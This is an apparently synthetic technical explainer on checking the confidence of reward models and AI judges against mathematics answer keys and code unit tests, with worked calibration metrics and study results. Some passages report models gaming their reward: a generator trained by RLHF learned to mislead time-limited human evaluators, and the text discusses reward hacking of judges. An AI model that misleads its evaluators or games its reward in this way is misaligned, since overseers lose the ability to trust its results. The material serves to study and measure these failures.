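# Checking reward-model confidence against mathematics problems and unit-tested code

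## Reward models, their confidence, and checks against known truth

A reward model scores another model's output. In training, developers use the scores to push the generator (the model that writes the answers, also called the policy during training) toward whatever scores high. After training, the generator can write a dozen answers to one question, and the scores determine which of them the user sees. People read very few of these answers, so a scoring mistake directly affects what the generator learns or what the user gets.

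Some reward models also indicate how sure they are of their scores. If a reward model's uncertainty is higher on the judgments it gets wrong, a developer could ignore the doubtful scores, or hand those answers to a person or a stronger model. Testing this requires knowing which judgments are wrong. For most of what language models write, such as advice, summaries and essays, the only way to know is to ask people, and many of these reward models were trained on people's ratings to begin with. Answers to mathematics problems can instead be checked against known solutions, and programs can be checked by running tests.

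### Kinds of reward model

The commonest kind learns from comparisons. A person or an AI looks at two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and from many such marks the model learns to give the preferred response the higher number. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training method of that name (RLHF for short), sets out the standard form, the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives responses A and B the numbers $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

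$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The predicted chance that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give a 73% chance, and so do 102 and 101. A single score from a *preference-trained reward model* is therefore not a probability that the response is right, though applying $\sigma$ to it gives a number between 0 and 1. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) applied $\sigma$ to the scores of a strong recent model of this kind, which predicted 0.90 where the true rate of correct answers was 0.47.

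An *outcome reward model* learns from whole solutions labeled right or wrong, and outputs a probability that a solution is right. The label usually comes from the final answer alone, so a solution that reaches the right answer by luck, through bad reasoning, gets the same label as a good one.

A *process reward model* judges each step of a solution. *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (Ye, Melo and colleagues, 2025) describes multiplying the step probabilities as the usual way to score the whole solution. Ten steps at 0.95 each give about 0.60, so a long solution can look doubtful even when no single step does.

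The last type is the *judge*, a general language model prompted or adapted to act as a reward model. It can judge whole solutions or single steps. Ye and colleagues ask theirs whether a step contains an error, take the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no" as its next word, and rescale them to sum to one.

Lambert traces outcome reward models to the 2021 paper that introduced GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The paper describes "verifiers" trained to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer. A 2022 paper introduced the name "outcome reward models" and compared them with models that score the reasoning so far. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) gave both kinds the form that Lambert treats as standard, and was released with PRM800K, a large set of human labels on single steps.

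### Errors that raters share

A developer might train a reward model on people's ratings and then test it on fresh ratings from the same people. If those people reliably mistake fluent, well-laid-out wrong solutions for right ones, the reward model learns to score such solutions high, and it passes the test because the fresh ratings favour them too. Its confidence would also seem justified, because it gave a 95% chance that the raters would like a solution and they did.

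More raters help only with errors that differ from rater to rater. If each of 25 raters has an independent 30% chance of misjudging an item, their majority is wrong less than 2% of the time. But if they all misjudge the same 30% of items, the majority is wrong on 30%, however many raters there are. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make this argument about raters who work under the same stressful conditions. If stress shifts many judgments in the same direction, averaging doesn't remove the shift, and the reward model learns it. They offer a hypothesis and a plan for an audit, but have no data yet on whether stress has this effect. The statistical argument holds whatever causes the shift.

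*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes whether an output is correct, whether a human evaluator with limited time approves of it, and the training reward, which imitates the evaluator and inherits the evaluator's weaknesses. In the programming experiment, a program counted as correct if it passed all the unit tests that came with the problem. (A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one.) Each problem had 34 tests on average, which people had written with no time limit. Evaluators in a pilot study tended to write only two or three easy tests, so the training reward was given to any program that passed the two easiest tests. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering then judged programs the generator wrote before and after training on this reward, with ten minutes for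 each program. They approved of the programs 14.3 percentage points more often after training, and their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The full set of unit tests showed that correctness had barely changed, though someone who saw only the approvals would have concluded that the generator had improved a good deal.

Replacing the people with AI judges does not remove the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that each AI judge it studied inflated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because a judge tends to mark a wrong answer correct when it would have given the same answer. Using judges from several companies helps less than one would hope, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same provider.

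*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines twelve errors that one judge made with a confidence of 0.98 or more on a set of rated dialogue turns. Three other models judged the same items, and 35 of their 36 verdicts repeated the error. If the models' mistakes were independent, about 15 would have. An "error" here means disagreement with a human rating, so when all four models disagree with a rater, we can't tell from the ratings alone who is wrong.

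Mathematics and code avoid this problem because a program can compare a final answer with the answer key, or run the code against its tests, without relying on anyone's opinion of how convincing the solution looks. People wrote the keys and tests, and some are faulty. But there is no particular reason for those faults to fall on the same items as the errors of a reward model that learned from quick comparisons, whereas the errors in a second round of quick comparisons very likely would.

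### The score is not the confidence

The *score* is the reward model's stated probability that a solution or a step is right. The *verdict* is the right-or-wrong judgment based on the score, usually with a cutoff of 0.5. *Confidence* is how likely the verdict is to be correct, judging by the reward model's own signals, and uncertainty is its opposite. A low score can therefore come with high confidence. A score of 0.05 gives a verdict of wrong with 95% confidence, while a score of 0.52 gives a verdict of right with almost no confidence.

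People mix these up constantly, partly because the simplest measure of confidence comes straight out of the score. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, take the probability of whichever verdict the judge gave. With a score of $p$ and two possible verdicts, that is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. The main signals in use are these:

- The score itself, or how far it lies from the cutoff.
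- Disagreement in an ensemble, meaning the spread of scores across several reward models that differ in their random starting points or in part of their training data.
- Disagreement among sampled verdicts. One judge reasons through the same item several times, and the signal is how often its verdict changes.
- A separately predicted reliability, an extra output that developers train for the purpose.

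Developers usually estimate the uncertainty of preference-trained reward models with ensembles. To save computation, they often train only several small scoring heads on top of one shared language model. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares a range of such designs. It uses the mean of the heads as a response's score and their standard deviation as the uncertainty, and combines the two into an interval around the score. A comparison counts as confident when the two responses' intervals do not overlap. *RewardUQ* checks these predictions against preference labels, so a "confident false" prediction is a confident disagreement with a rater, who may be wrong.

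For sampled verdicts, Ye and colleagues have the judge write ten separate critiques of a step, each ending in a yes or a no, and compute the entropy of the result:

$$H = -\sum_{e} p(e)\,\log p(e)$$

Here $p(e)$ is the judge's total probability for verdict $e$ across the ten critiques, after normalisation. The entropy is near zero when all ten critiques strongly favour the same verdict, and reaches its maximum when there is an even split.

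*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the fourth signal. It replaces a process reward model's single output with several, each estimating a different quantile of the chance that the generator will reach the right answer from the current point. If the 10% quantile estimate is accurate, the true chance lies above it nine times in ten. A low 10% estimate is therefore a warning even when the middle estimate is high.

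Disagreement among the members of an ensemble cannot reveal an error they all share. Suppose each member's score is the true value plus a shared error plus an error of its own. Subtracting one member's score from another's cancels the true value and the shared error, leaving only the difference between their individual errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves the general version and concludes that a committee's disagreement cannot by itself rank the errors that all its judges endorse. Ten critiques by one judge have the same limitation if the judge misunderstands the problem in the same way each time. An ensemble that learned from a group of raters is therefore most likely to miss the errors those raters share, which is a further reason to test its confidence against an external source of truth.

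### Running the test

With checkable problems the test itself is fairly mechanical.

1. Sample solutions. The tester picks problems with known answers and has one or more generators write several solutions to each. The set needs plenty of right and plenty of wrong ones. How hard the problems are and how strong the generator is fix the base rate, the share of items that are right, and most of the later numbers depend on it.
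2. Hide the reference. The reward model sees the problem and the solution and nothing else. With the answer key in view, its task shrinks to comparing two expressions.
3. Record the score and the uncertainty for every item, and fix the cutoff for verdicts before anyone looks at the results.
4. Run the checker, which marks each solution right or wrong.
5. Set aside some of the questions for any adjustment of the scores, and compare scores, verdicts and uncertainty with the checker's marks on the rest.

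Li and colleagues tested JEV, a commercial judge that returns a probability for each verdict and writes no text. When JEV had a trusted reference answer and only had to decide whether a reply matched it, it came within three points of GPT-6, a far more expensive judge. It trailed GPT-6 by 7 to 28 points on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles, where a judge has to work out what is correct without a reference.

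*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) describes a typical pair of checking programs, one for mathematics and one for code. For mathematics, the generator must end with a line stating its final answer, and the program parses that line and compares the number with the reference, within a tolerance. For code, the program extracts the longest code block in the response, strips any checks and print statements the generator added, and runs hidden tests in an isolated process with a time limit. The same study had an AI judge rate the outputs. On the harder checkable items, its ratings averaged 6.07 where the checker found the answer correct and 2.45 where it did not, and no item that failed the check was rated 6 or higher. These results are encouraging for the judge, but the set was small, with forty arithmetic word problems and forty harder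 items.

The checker reports only whether a solution is right or wrong. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that, in training, a reward for correct answers carries no signal about how confident a model should be in any one of them. The same is true in testing. A single wrong solution that scored 0.8 doesn't show that the score was inaccurate, since a fifth of such solutions should be wrong if the scores are accurate. Testing whether 0.8 means 80% requires a large group of solutions with that score.

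The split in the last step needs some care. Most reward models come out of training with scores that run too high or too low, and it is common to correct them with a small set of labelled items. Agnihotri and Kapoor use a standard two-parameter correction, the Platt fit:

$$r = \sigma\big(a \cdot \operatorname{logit}(p) + b\big), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Fitting to 1,024 labelled answers to mathematics problems, written by models other than the one later trained, gave $a = 1.036$ and $b = -0.556$. These values turn a raw score of 0.9 into about 0.85 and a raw score of 0.6 into about 0.47, and the second change is enough to flip the verdict. If the same items were used to fit $a$ and $b$ and to test the scores, the scores would look better calibrated than they are.

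Dividing the solutions at random does not fully solve this, because eight solutions to one problem share its difficulty and often the same wrong answer. A correction fitted to four of them therefore has an advantage on the other four. The split has to be by question, so that all solutions to a problem fall on the same side. Agnihotri and Kapoor do this in their tests on fixed data, and repeat the random division 20 times to see how much the result varies with the split. Li and colleagues likewise exclude from their held-out items any source question that appears in the data they used to set thresholds.

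### The measures, on one set of numbers

Suppose the test covers 100 solutions. The reward model scored 60 of them at 0.9, and the checker found 45 of those right. The model scored the other 40 at 0.6, and the checker found 20 of those right. The base rate is therefore 0.65. Every score is above 0.5, so every verdict is "right", and 35 of the verdicts are mistaken.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) groups solutions with similar scores, takes the gap between each group's average score and its share of correct solutions, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose 60% of the solutions have an average score of 0.9 and 75% of them are correct, while the other 40% have an average score of 0.6 and 50% of them are correct. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13. Because the average score is too high in both groups, the scores are too high by 0.13 on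 average.

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome, with 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The 45 right solutions at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each, and the 15 wrong ones contribute 0.81 each. In the second group, each right solution contributes 0.16 and each wrong one 0.36. The total is 0.45 + 12.15 + 3.2 + 7.2 = 23, or 0.23 per solution. The 15 wrong solutions at 0.9 account for a little over half of the total.

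*AUROC* measures only how well the scores rank right solutions above wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right solution has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. There are 65 × 35 = 2,275 such pairs. In 45 × 20 = 900 of them the right solution scored 0.9 and the wrong one 0.6, and in another 1,075 the two tied. The AUROC is therefore (900 + 537.5) / 2,275, or about 0.63. Random guessing would give 0.5.

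*Rejection* tests what happens when the least certain verdicts are discarded. Dropping the 40 solutions at 0.6 leaves 60 verdicts, of which 45 are correct, and raises accuracy from 65% to 75%. It also discards 20 correct verdicts along with the 20 wrong ones. No threshold can remove the 15 remaining mistakes without removing every verdict.

A reward model that gave every one of these solutions 0.65 would have an ECE of exactly 0, because the solutions would form one group with an average score of 0.65, and 65% of them are right. It could do this without reading them. Its AUROC would be 0.5, and since all its verdicts would be equally certain, the 40 to discard could only be picked at random, which on average leaves accuracy unchanged. Lowering the original model's scores from 0.9 to 0.75 and from 0.6 to 0.5 (counting 0.5 as a verdict of "right") would also bring the ECE to 0, without changing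 the order of the solutions.

| Scores | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Accuracy on the 60 most certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 75% |
| 0.65 for every solution | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.5 | 65% (any 60) |
| 0.75 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.2125 | 0.63 | 75% |

ECE does not distinguish the second row from the third, and it ranks the useless constant far ahead of the original model. Park and colleagues warn about this collapse. Agnihotri and Kapoor report ECE but base no decisions on it. They rely instead on the Brier score and on log-loss, a similar measure that penalizes confident mistakes much more harshly.

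The Brier score isn't foolproof either. It puts the constant slightly ahead of the original scores, 0.2275 against 0.23. The ability to sort better solutions from worse is worth 0.015 on this scale, and the inflated scores cost 0.0175, so the original model loses by a hair to a number that anybody could have written down. Once the inflation is gone the sorting shows. The Brier score is a fair way to compare reward models only after each has had the same chance to correct its scores, and the AUROC belongs next to it. (The third row also cheats a little, since 0.75 and 0.5 come from the same 100 solutions. With a correction fitted on other questions the ECE would land somewhat above 0.)

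Which measure matters depends on the use. Park and colleagues note that only the order of the scores matters when picking the best of several answers to one question, so calibration is irrelevant there. A fixed rule such as "accept anything above 0.8" depends on calibration. That rule accepts 60 solutions in the first row and none in the third, even though the model sorts them identically in both.

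Developers rarely discard doubtful verdicts. Li and colleagues send them to a stronger judge. Using a threshold fixed in advance, JEV sent 31% of 1,610 held-out comparisons to GPT-6. Together the two were 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of its cost. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) has the judge accept its own verdict if it is confident without help, search the web if it is not, and give no verdict if that fails too.

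Both have to set a threshold from a limited number of labelled items, and it is easy to set it wrong. In the example, 15 mistakes among 60 accepted verdicts is an error rate of 25%, but with so few items the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 36%. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* sets its thresholds using the higher estimate. Li and colleagues found that a similar precaution, with about 100 labels, cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%.

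### AUROC for the solution and AUROC for the verdict

The AUROC above measures how well the scores rank right solutions above wrong ones. Some studies report this number, while others use the same name for how well confidence ranks correct *verdicts* above mistaken ones. The two are equal in the worked example because every verdict there is "right", so a verdict is correct exactly when the solution is right. In general they can differ widely.

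In another set of 100 solutions, the reward model scores 50 at 0.9, of which 45 are right, and 50 at 0.1, of which 5 are right. It separates right solutions from wrong ones very well, with an AUROC of 0.90. But a score of 0.1 means 0.9 confidence that the solution is wrong, so the model's confidence is 0.9 on all 100 verdicts, including the ten that are mistaken. The AUROC for telling correct verdicts from mistaken ones is therefore exactly 0.5. The model is good by most standards and well calibrated, but its uncertainty doesn't help find its mistakes.

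Psychologists draw the same distinction in people, between how well a subject can tell two kinds of item apart (type 1) and how well the subject's confidence tracks the subject's own mistakes (type 2). *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) applies both measures to language models. The central question about reward models is type 2. Ye and colleagues compute their AUROC for the event that a verdict is correct, which fits this question. Li and colleagues count errors as the positive cases and rank verdicts by one minus the confidence, which is equivalent. Agnihotri and Kapoor's AUROC measures how well scores rank right solutions above wrong ones, so a high value is evidence about the scores and may not carry over to the confidence. A Platt fit with a positive $a$ keeps the solutions in the same order, so it leaves the type 1 AUROC unchanged, but it can change the type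 2 AUROC because some verdicts flip when their scores cross 0.5.

The verdict version scores each reward model on a different set of mistakes. A model that fixes all the errors it was unsure of can end up with a lower score than before, because the mistakes it still makes are the ones it makes confidently. Pooling different kinds of items can also mislead. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), which measures the confidence of 33 language models in their own answers to exam questions, describes one with an overall type 2 AUROC of 0.712. That model scored 0.889 on applied subjects but 0.485 on natural science, slightly worse than chance.

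## Judging final answers to mathematics problems

### What an answer checker compares

An answer checker uses only a solution's final answer, which most test prompts make easy to find. Agnihotri and Kapoor told their generator to put its final answer in a box, a formatting command that a program can search for. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, describe the usual routine. A program extracts the answer by fixed rules, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the reference. Some checkers use a language model for the extraction. This method is fast and takes little compute, but it doesn't work for proofs, which have no single final answer.

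Comparing two answers requires a test of mathematical equality, because the same answer can be written as 1/2, 0.5 or 2/4. The tool used in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) simplifies both expressions symbolically and also compares their numerical values, with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. With this tool, √8 matches 2√2, but 0.333 does not match 1/3.

A response that reaches its length limit before stating an answer normally counts as wrong, however good its reasoning. Agnihotri and Kapoor capped responses at 3,072 tokens (word fragments), and their two most improved generators hit the cap on more than 60% of their attempts at AIME, a hard American school competition.

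The outcome verdict covers only whether the final answer matches the key, so a solution can be marked correct despite nonsensical reasoning, or marked wrong because of a slip in the last line of otherwise sound work.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

How often faulty reasoning leads to the right answer depends on the problems, the model writing the solutions and how strict the graders are. On grade-school word problems, this was already fairly rare in 2022. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) found reasoning errors in 3.4% of the right-answer solutions from their best system, compared with 14.0% in the best earlier results.

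The results are far worse for competition problems. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had two reasoning models of early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, attempt 146 such problems. The models got 117 final answers right. Over three rounds of review, mathematics graduate students with competition experience found sound reasoning in only 49.6% of those 117 solutions, and in none of the 13 for International Mathematical Olympiad problems. They required every step to follow from the ones before it, so a solution that spotted a pattern in small cases and guessed the rest failed. Olympiad problems are hard mainly because of the proof, which a generator can often skip if it only has to give a number.

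In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested the stronger models GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 237 solutions to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, 154 reached the right answer, and 24 of those (16%) contained a reasoning error. Any false claim counted as an error, even if it didn't affect the answer, but a missing justification did not. Excluding missing justifications would by itself make the rate lower than Guo and colleagues' rate, and the questions are in physics rather than mathematics, so the two figures don't show how much newer models have improved. The 16% is also uncertain. Physicists and a panel of AI models labelled the solutions separately, and they agreed on whether a solution contained an error in only 79% of the cases both had labelled. The lead author settled 16 of the 24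 cases himself.

The routes to a lucky answer are varied. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted 131 flaws in right-answer solutions by a small generator trained on final answers alone. Their examples include these:

- The solution cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4, which happens to be correct.
- It finds x = −5 where the true value is 5, but the question asks for |x|.
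- It assumes that a triangle is equilateral, and the largest possible triangle turns out to be equilateral.
- It divides by x without checking that x isn't zero. (Skipped conditions of this kind were the commonest flaw, with 34 cases.)
- After some confused working, the correct answer simply appears.

Mang and colleagues call the last kind a "miracle step" and suspect that the generator has memorised the answer. When they made it answer without reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely replies for 83% of the problems where it had produced a miracle step, and for 63% of the problems where its solution had other flaws. They describe the link to memorisation as a correlation, which is fair, since some answers may be easy to guess.

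Larger models less often reach right answers through faulty reasoning. On 32 questions, GPT-5 gave 29 right answers, 4 of them through faulty reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 27, 8 of them through faulty reasoning, and o4-mini gave 25, 12 of them through faulty reasoning. But Mang and colleagues chose questions that their small generator had answered correctly only through faulty reasoning, so ordinary problems should give lower rates.

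When solutions are judged by their final answers, a reward model can be marked wrong for correctly rejecting flawed reasoning, and this can distort a test of its confidence. Suppose 65 of 100 solutions have the right answer and 10 of those 65 contain an error, which is roughly the mix in Yeadon and colleagues' set. A reward model that correctly separates sound solutions from flawed ones, with full confidence in every verdict, would disagree with the answer checker only on those 10. Because it is as confident in those verdicts as in the rest, its confidence would distinguish correct verdicts from mistaken ones with an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing. At the rate that Guo and colleagues found, it would disagree with the checker on half of the right answers.

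The usual remedy is to ask the reward model only whether the final answer is correct, which is also what the checker tests. Agnihotri and Kapoor do this, and they tell the model to count a missing answer as incorrect. Correct answers reached through flawed reasoning still lower the reward model's accuracy, because the reasoning is most of the evidence it has.

Showing a reward model the answer key doesn't help it assess the reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues gave eight judges solutions with and without a reference answer certified as correct. The reference answer raised the judges' average accuracy from 0.64 to 0.80, weighting flawed and clean solutions equally. All of the improvement in catching flaws came from solutions with wrong answers. When the answer was right but the reasoning was flawed, the judges caught no more errors than they did without the reference. When the researchers instead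 certified a solution's own wrong answer as correct, the share of these solutions that the judges flagged fell by 66 percentage points. The confidence of a judge that sees the answer key therefore mostly reflects whether the two answers match.

Right answers with faulty reasoning become a bigger problem when a generator gets many attempts. Mang and colleagues gave their answer-trained generator 1,024 tries at each AIME 2024 problem. It reached the right answer at least once on 58% of the problems, but on only 27% when Gemini 2.5 Pro also had to approve the reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that selecting the best attempt with a reward model doesn't solve this, because right answers with faulty reasoning appeared at every number of samples and under every selection method they tried.

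### A judge tested while its generator trains

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor used a judge's scores to train a generator and had an answer checker mark every answer the generator wrote during training. The marks did not influence the training, so they show how accurate the judge was as the generator's answers changed, which a test on a fixed set of solutions could not.

The judge comes from the authors' own company, FuturixAI. It has 26 billion parameters and builds on Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available language model. FuturixAI trained a new output layer that takes the model's internal state and returns a probability for each of a list of named options, without writing any text. An ordinary judge's score comes from its next-word probabilities. The company trained its judge for general decisions, not on reward-model data. For a mathematics problem, the options are that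 the final answer is correct or incorrect.

Agnihotri and Kapoor then correct the judge's scores in two ways. Language models tend to favour an option because of its place in the list, so they put every question twice, with the options in opposite orders, and average the two scores for "correct". Without this step, an ordinary judge loses 5.4 points of accuracy on a mixed set of answers, while the FuturixAI judge loses at most 0.8. The second correction is the two-parameter Platt fit on 1,024 labelled answers written by four other models (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku). The fit stayed frozen throughout training.

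The generator was Qwen3-1.7B, which is tiny by comparison. Its training method, GRPO, has the generator write several answers to one problem, compares each score with the group's average, and makes the above-average answers more likely. With 32 problems at a time, 8 answers to each and 100 steps, a run produces 25,600 answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor kept everything else fixed and changed only the source of the scores:

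- the FuturixAI judge;
- an ordinary judge on the same Qwen backbone, with an identical prompt and the same two corrections, which isolates the effect of the new output layer;
- the answer key, which shows the most one could hope for;
- a coin flip, which catches any gain that comes from the training procedure and not from the scores.

The coin flip is a good idea because earlier work found that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when the rewards are random. The researchers also wrote down six hypotheses before running the training experiments. Afterwards they marked three as supported, two as fully supported in only part of the test, and one as only partly supported.

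| Source of scores | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Generator's accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | | | 72.2% |
| Coin flip | | | | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge, same backbone | 0.141 | 0.106 | 0.943 | 75.5% |
| FuturixAI judge | 0.074 | 0.077 | 0.956 | 76.8% |
| Answer key | | | | 76.9% |

(MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems held out from training. The three measures in the middle describe the judge's scores on the 25,600 answers from its own run, so the two judges scored slightly different answers.)

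The FuturixAI judge's calibration error is about half that of the ordinary judge on answers from a generator that was not used to calibrate either one. The FuturixAI judge's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the generator's true accuracy for the whole run, while the ordinary judge's scores were 0.09 to 0.13 too low. The FuturixAI judge's scores did not climb relative to the true accuracy, as they would have if the generator had been learning to exploit the judge.

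An AUROC of 0.956 pools answers to different problems, which inflates the score of any judge that can tell easy problems from hard ones. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) gives a sense of the size of this effect. It tests ways to detect a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's wrong answers to 500 grade-school problems. The model's uncertainty about its next words gave an AUROC of about 0.72, while response length alone gave 0.85, because long answers usually mean hard problems. Any test of a reward model's scores on mathematics ought to include length as a baseline.

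Agnihotri and Kapoor avoid this by comparing answers within groups of eight that all address the same problem. In groups with exactly one right answer, the FuturixAI judge ranked it first 59% of the time and the ordinary judge 52%, where chance is 12.5%. These figures are more modest than 0.956 against 0.943, and I think they are more useful for picking the best of eight answers.

The generator trained with the judge did as well as the one trained with the answer key, and far better than the one trained with the coin flip. Whether the better calibration helped is unclear. The 1.3-point lead over the generator trained with the ordinary judge is within the noise (the 95% interval runs from −0.5 to +3.1), and evaluating one saved generator twice gave 73.9% and 74.85%. Better calibration should make little difference, because GRPO depends mostly on how the judge ranks answers to the same problem.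 It subtracts the group average, so if all eight scores are too low by the same amount, the error cancels. A better ranking also can't help in the 57% of groups where the answers were all right or all wrong.

These results come from the people who built the judge. They trained it with one random seed and one small generator, about a fifteenth of the judge's size. MATH, the source of both the training and test problems, has been public since 2021, so the judge may have memorized some of the answers. (Mang and colleagues' probe found that even a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model could often produce the right answer to a competition problem without any reasoning.) The ordinary judge has the same backbone and probably any memorized answers too, so comparing the two can't show how much of the judge's accuracy would carry over to new problems.

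### Hard problems: good ranking, bad calibration

These results came from training problems that the generator could mostly solve. Agnihotri and Kapoor also ran the experiment on the 1,758 of 5,584 problems where the untrained generator got at most three of eight answers right. The judge's scores on these problems averaged 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were right. The ECE rose to 0.11, while the AUROC was still 0.89.

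To see how the ranking can hold up while the calibration fails, split the log-odds that a solution is right into two parts. Write $s$ for whatever the judge picks up from a solution, and $\pi$ for the base rate. Then Bayes' rule gives

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{right} \mid s) = \log \frac{P(s \mid \text{right})}{P(s \mid \text{wrong})} + \operatorname{logit}(\pi)$$

The first term measures how strongly the evidence points to a right answer. The second term is the same for every solution in the set. When developers fit a correction to labelled answers, the share of those answers that are right goes into the constant $b$. That share was 36% for the 1,024 answers that Agnihotri and Kapoor used, and 17% on the hard problems.

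Suppose the harder problems changed only the base rate. Then every score is too high by the same amount in log-odds:

$$\operatorname{logit}(0.36) - \operatorname{logit}(0.17) \approx -0.58 + 1.59 \approx 1.0$$

A score of 0.9 should be 0.77, a score of 0.7 should be 0.46, and a score of 0.3 should be 0.13. These corrections keep the scores in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change, because it measures how right answers rank against wrong ones regardless of how many there are of each.

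The same reasoning predicts that scores will be too low wherever the generator is right more than 36% of the time, and in the main run they were. Agnihotri and Kapoor similarly explain that they fitted the correction on answers of mixed difficulty, and that it doesn't carry over to a set where 83% of answers are wrong. They suggest refitting it on about a hundred labelled hard answers, but haven't yet tried this on hard mathematics.

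The base rate can't fully explain the difference, since the AUROC fell from 0.956 to 0.89. Hard problems are presumably harder to judge as well as to solve. A set with only hard problems also has fewer of the easy comparisons between problems that inflate a pooled AUROC.

Agnihotri and Kapoor say that the judge became overconfident, by which they mean that its scores were too high. An inflated score makes the judge too sure of its verdict only when the score is above the cutoff. For example, an answer that scores 0.3 gets a verdict of "wrong" with 70% confidence. If the score should have been 0.13, the judge should have been 87% confident, so it was not confident enough.

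At a cutoff of 0.5, the judge accepted 65% of the right answers and 9% to 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 17 are right, so the judge accepts 11 right answers and about 8 wrong ones. Roughly 42% of its "right" verdicts are therefore mistaken, compared with about 7% of its "wrong" verdicts. In total it makes around 14 mistakes, while marking every answer wrong would produce 17.

This calibration error is a problem for using the confidence directly. Scores of 0.7 and 0.3 both count as 70% confidence, but if the shift is about 1.0 in log-odds, the verdict at 0.7 is correct only 46% of the time and the verdict at 0.3 is correct 87% of the time. Anyone who sorted verdicts by confidence, to send the doubtful ones to a stronger judge, would give these two the same priority. So the error can distort the ranking of verdicts even though it doesn't affect the ranking of solutions. The 0.89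 is a type 1 figure, which measures the ranking of solutions. Agnihotri and Kapoor don't report the type 2 figure, which would show whether uncertainty is higher on the mistakes.

A refit would help here. Lowering every score by 1.0 in log-odds turns 0.7 into 0.46, which flips the verdict to the one more likely to be correct and gives it a confidence close to 50%. But estimating the size of the shift requires some labelled answers from the hard problems, and a developer who didn't know the problems had become harder wouldn't know a refit was needed.

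The judge also seemed to work less well than the answer key for training on the hard problems. Training with only the judge raised accuracy on MATH500 from 72.2% to 74.1%, while training with the answer key raised it to 75.3%. In the judge-only run, the judge also gave partial credit for the correct early steps of a failed solution. One run of each can't establish a gap of that size, but accuracy on the training problems was also lower with the judge by the end (19.6% against 23.0%). Right answers earned an average reward of 0.73 from the judge and wrong ones 0.41, where the key gives 1 and 0. GRPO cancels a constant error within a group, but it can't restore the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers, which was about a third as large with the judge.

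### Preference-trained reward models on single answers

This test is harder for a preference-trained reward model, which isn't trained to predict whether a single answer is right. Agnihotri and Kapoor included one such model, Skywork-Reward-V2, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 26 million comparisons. They tested it on 5,120 answers from five domains, including mathematics. This is the model whose raw scores implied a 0.90 probability of being right where 0.47 of answers were right.

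A Platt fit on 100 labelled answers corrects the average confidence and lowers the ECE from 0.455 to 0.073. It doesn't change how the answers are ranked, so the AUROC stays at 0.708, about the same as for the ordinary Qwen judge (0.709) and well below the FuturixAI judge (0.809). The Brier score after the fit was 0.217, compared with about 0.249 for giving every answer the base rate of 0.47, so the scores carry some information about correctness, but not much.

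On benchmarks where the task is to prefer one response to another, the order of merit changes:

| Test | FuturixAI judge | Ordinary judge, same backbone | Preference-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answers, five domains (AUROC) | 0.809 | 0.709 | 0.708 |
| JudgeBench (accuracy) | 78.0% | 70.8% | 74.4% |
| RM-Bench (accuracy) | 89.1% | 84.8% | 95.1% |
| RewardBench 2 (accuracy) | 85.2% | 84.7% | 89.4% |

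Much of this follows from the Bradley–Terry model. It uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so training doesn't determine how the scores for one problem compare with those for another. Suppose the right and wrong answers to one problem score 5 and 3, and those to another score 1 and −1. The right answer scores higher within each problem, but when the four answers are pooled, the right answer at 1 ranks below the wrong answer at 3, so the AUROC is 0.75. A Platt fit uses the same slope and intercept for every problem, so it can't correct offsets that vary between problems.

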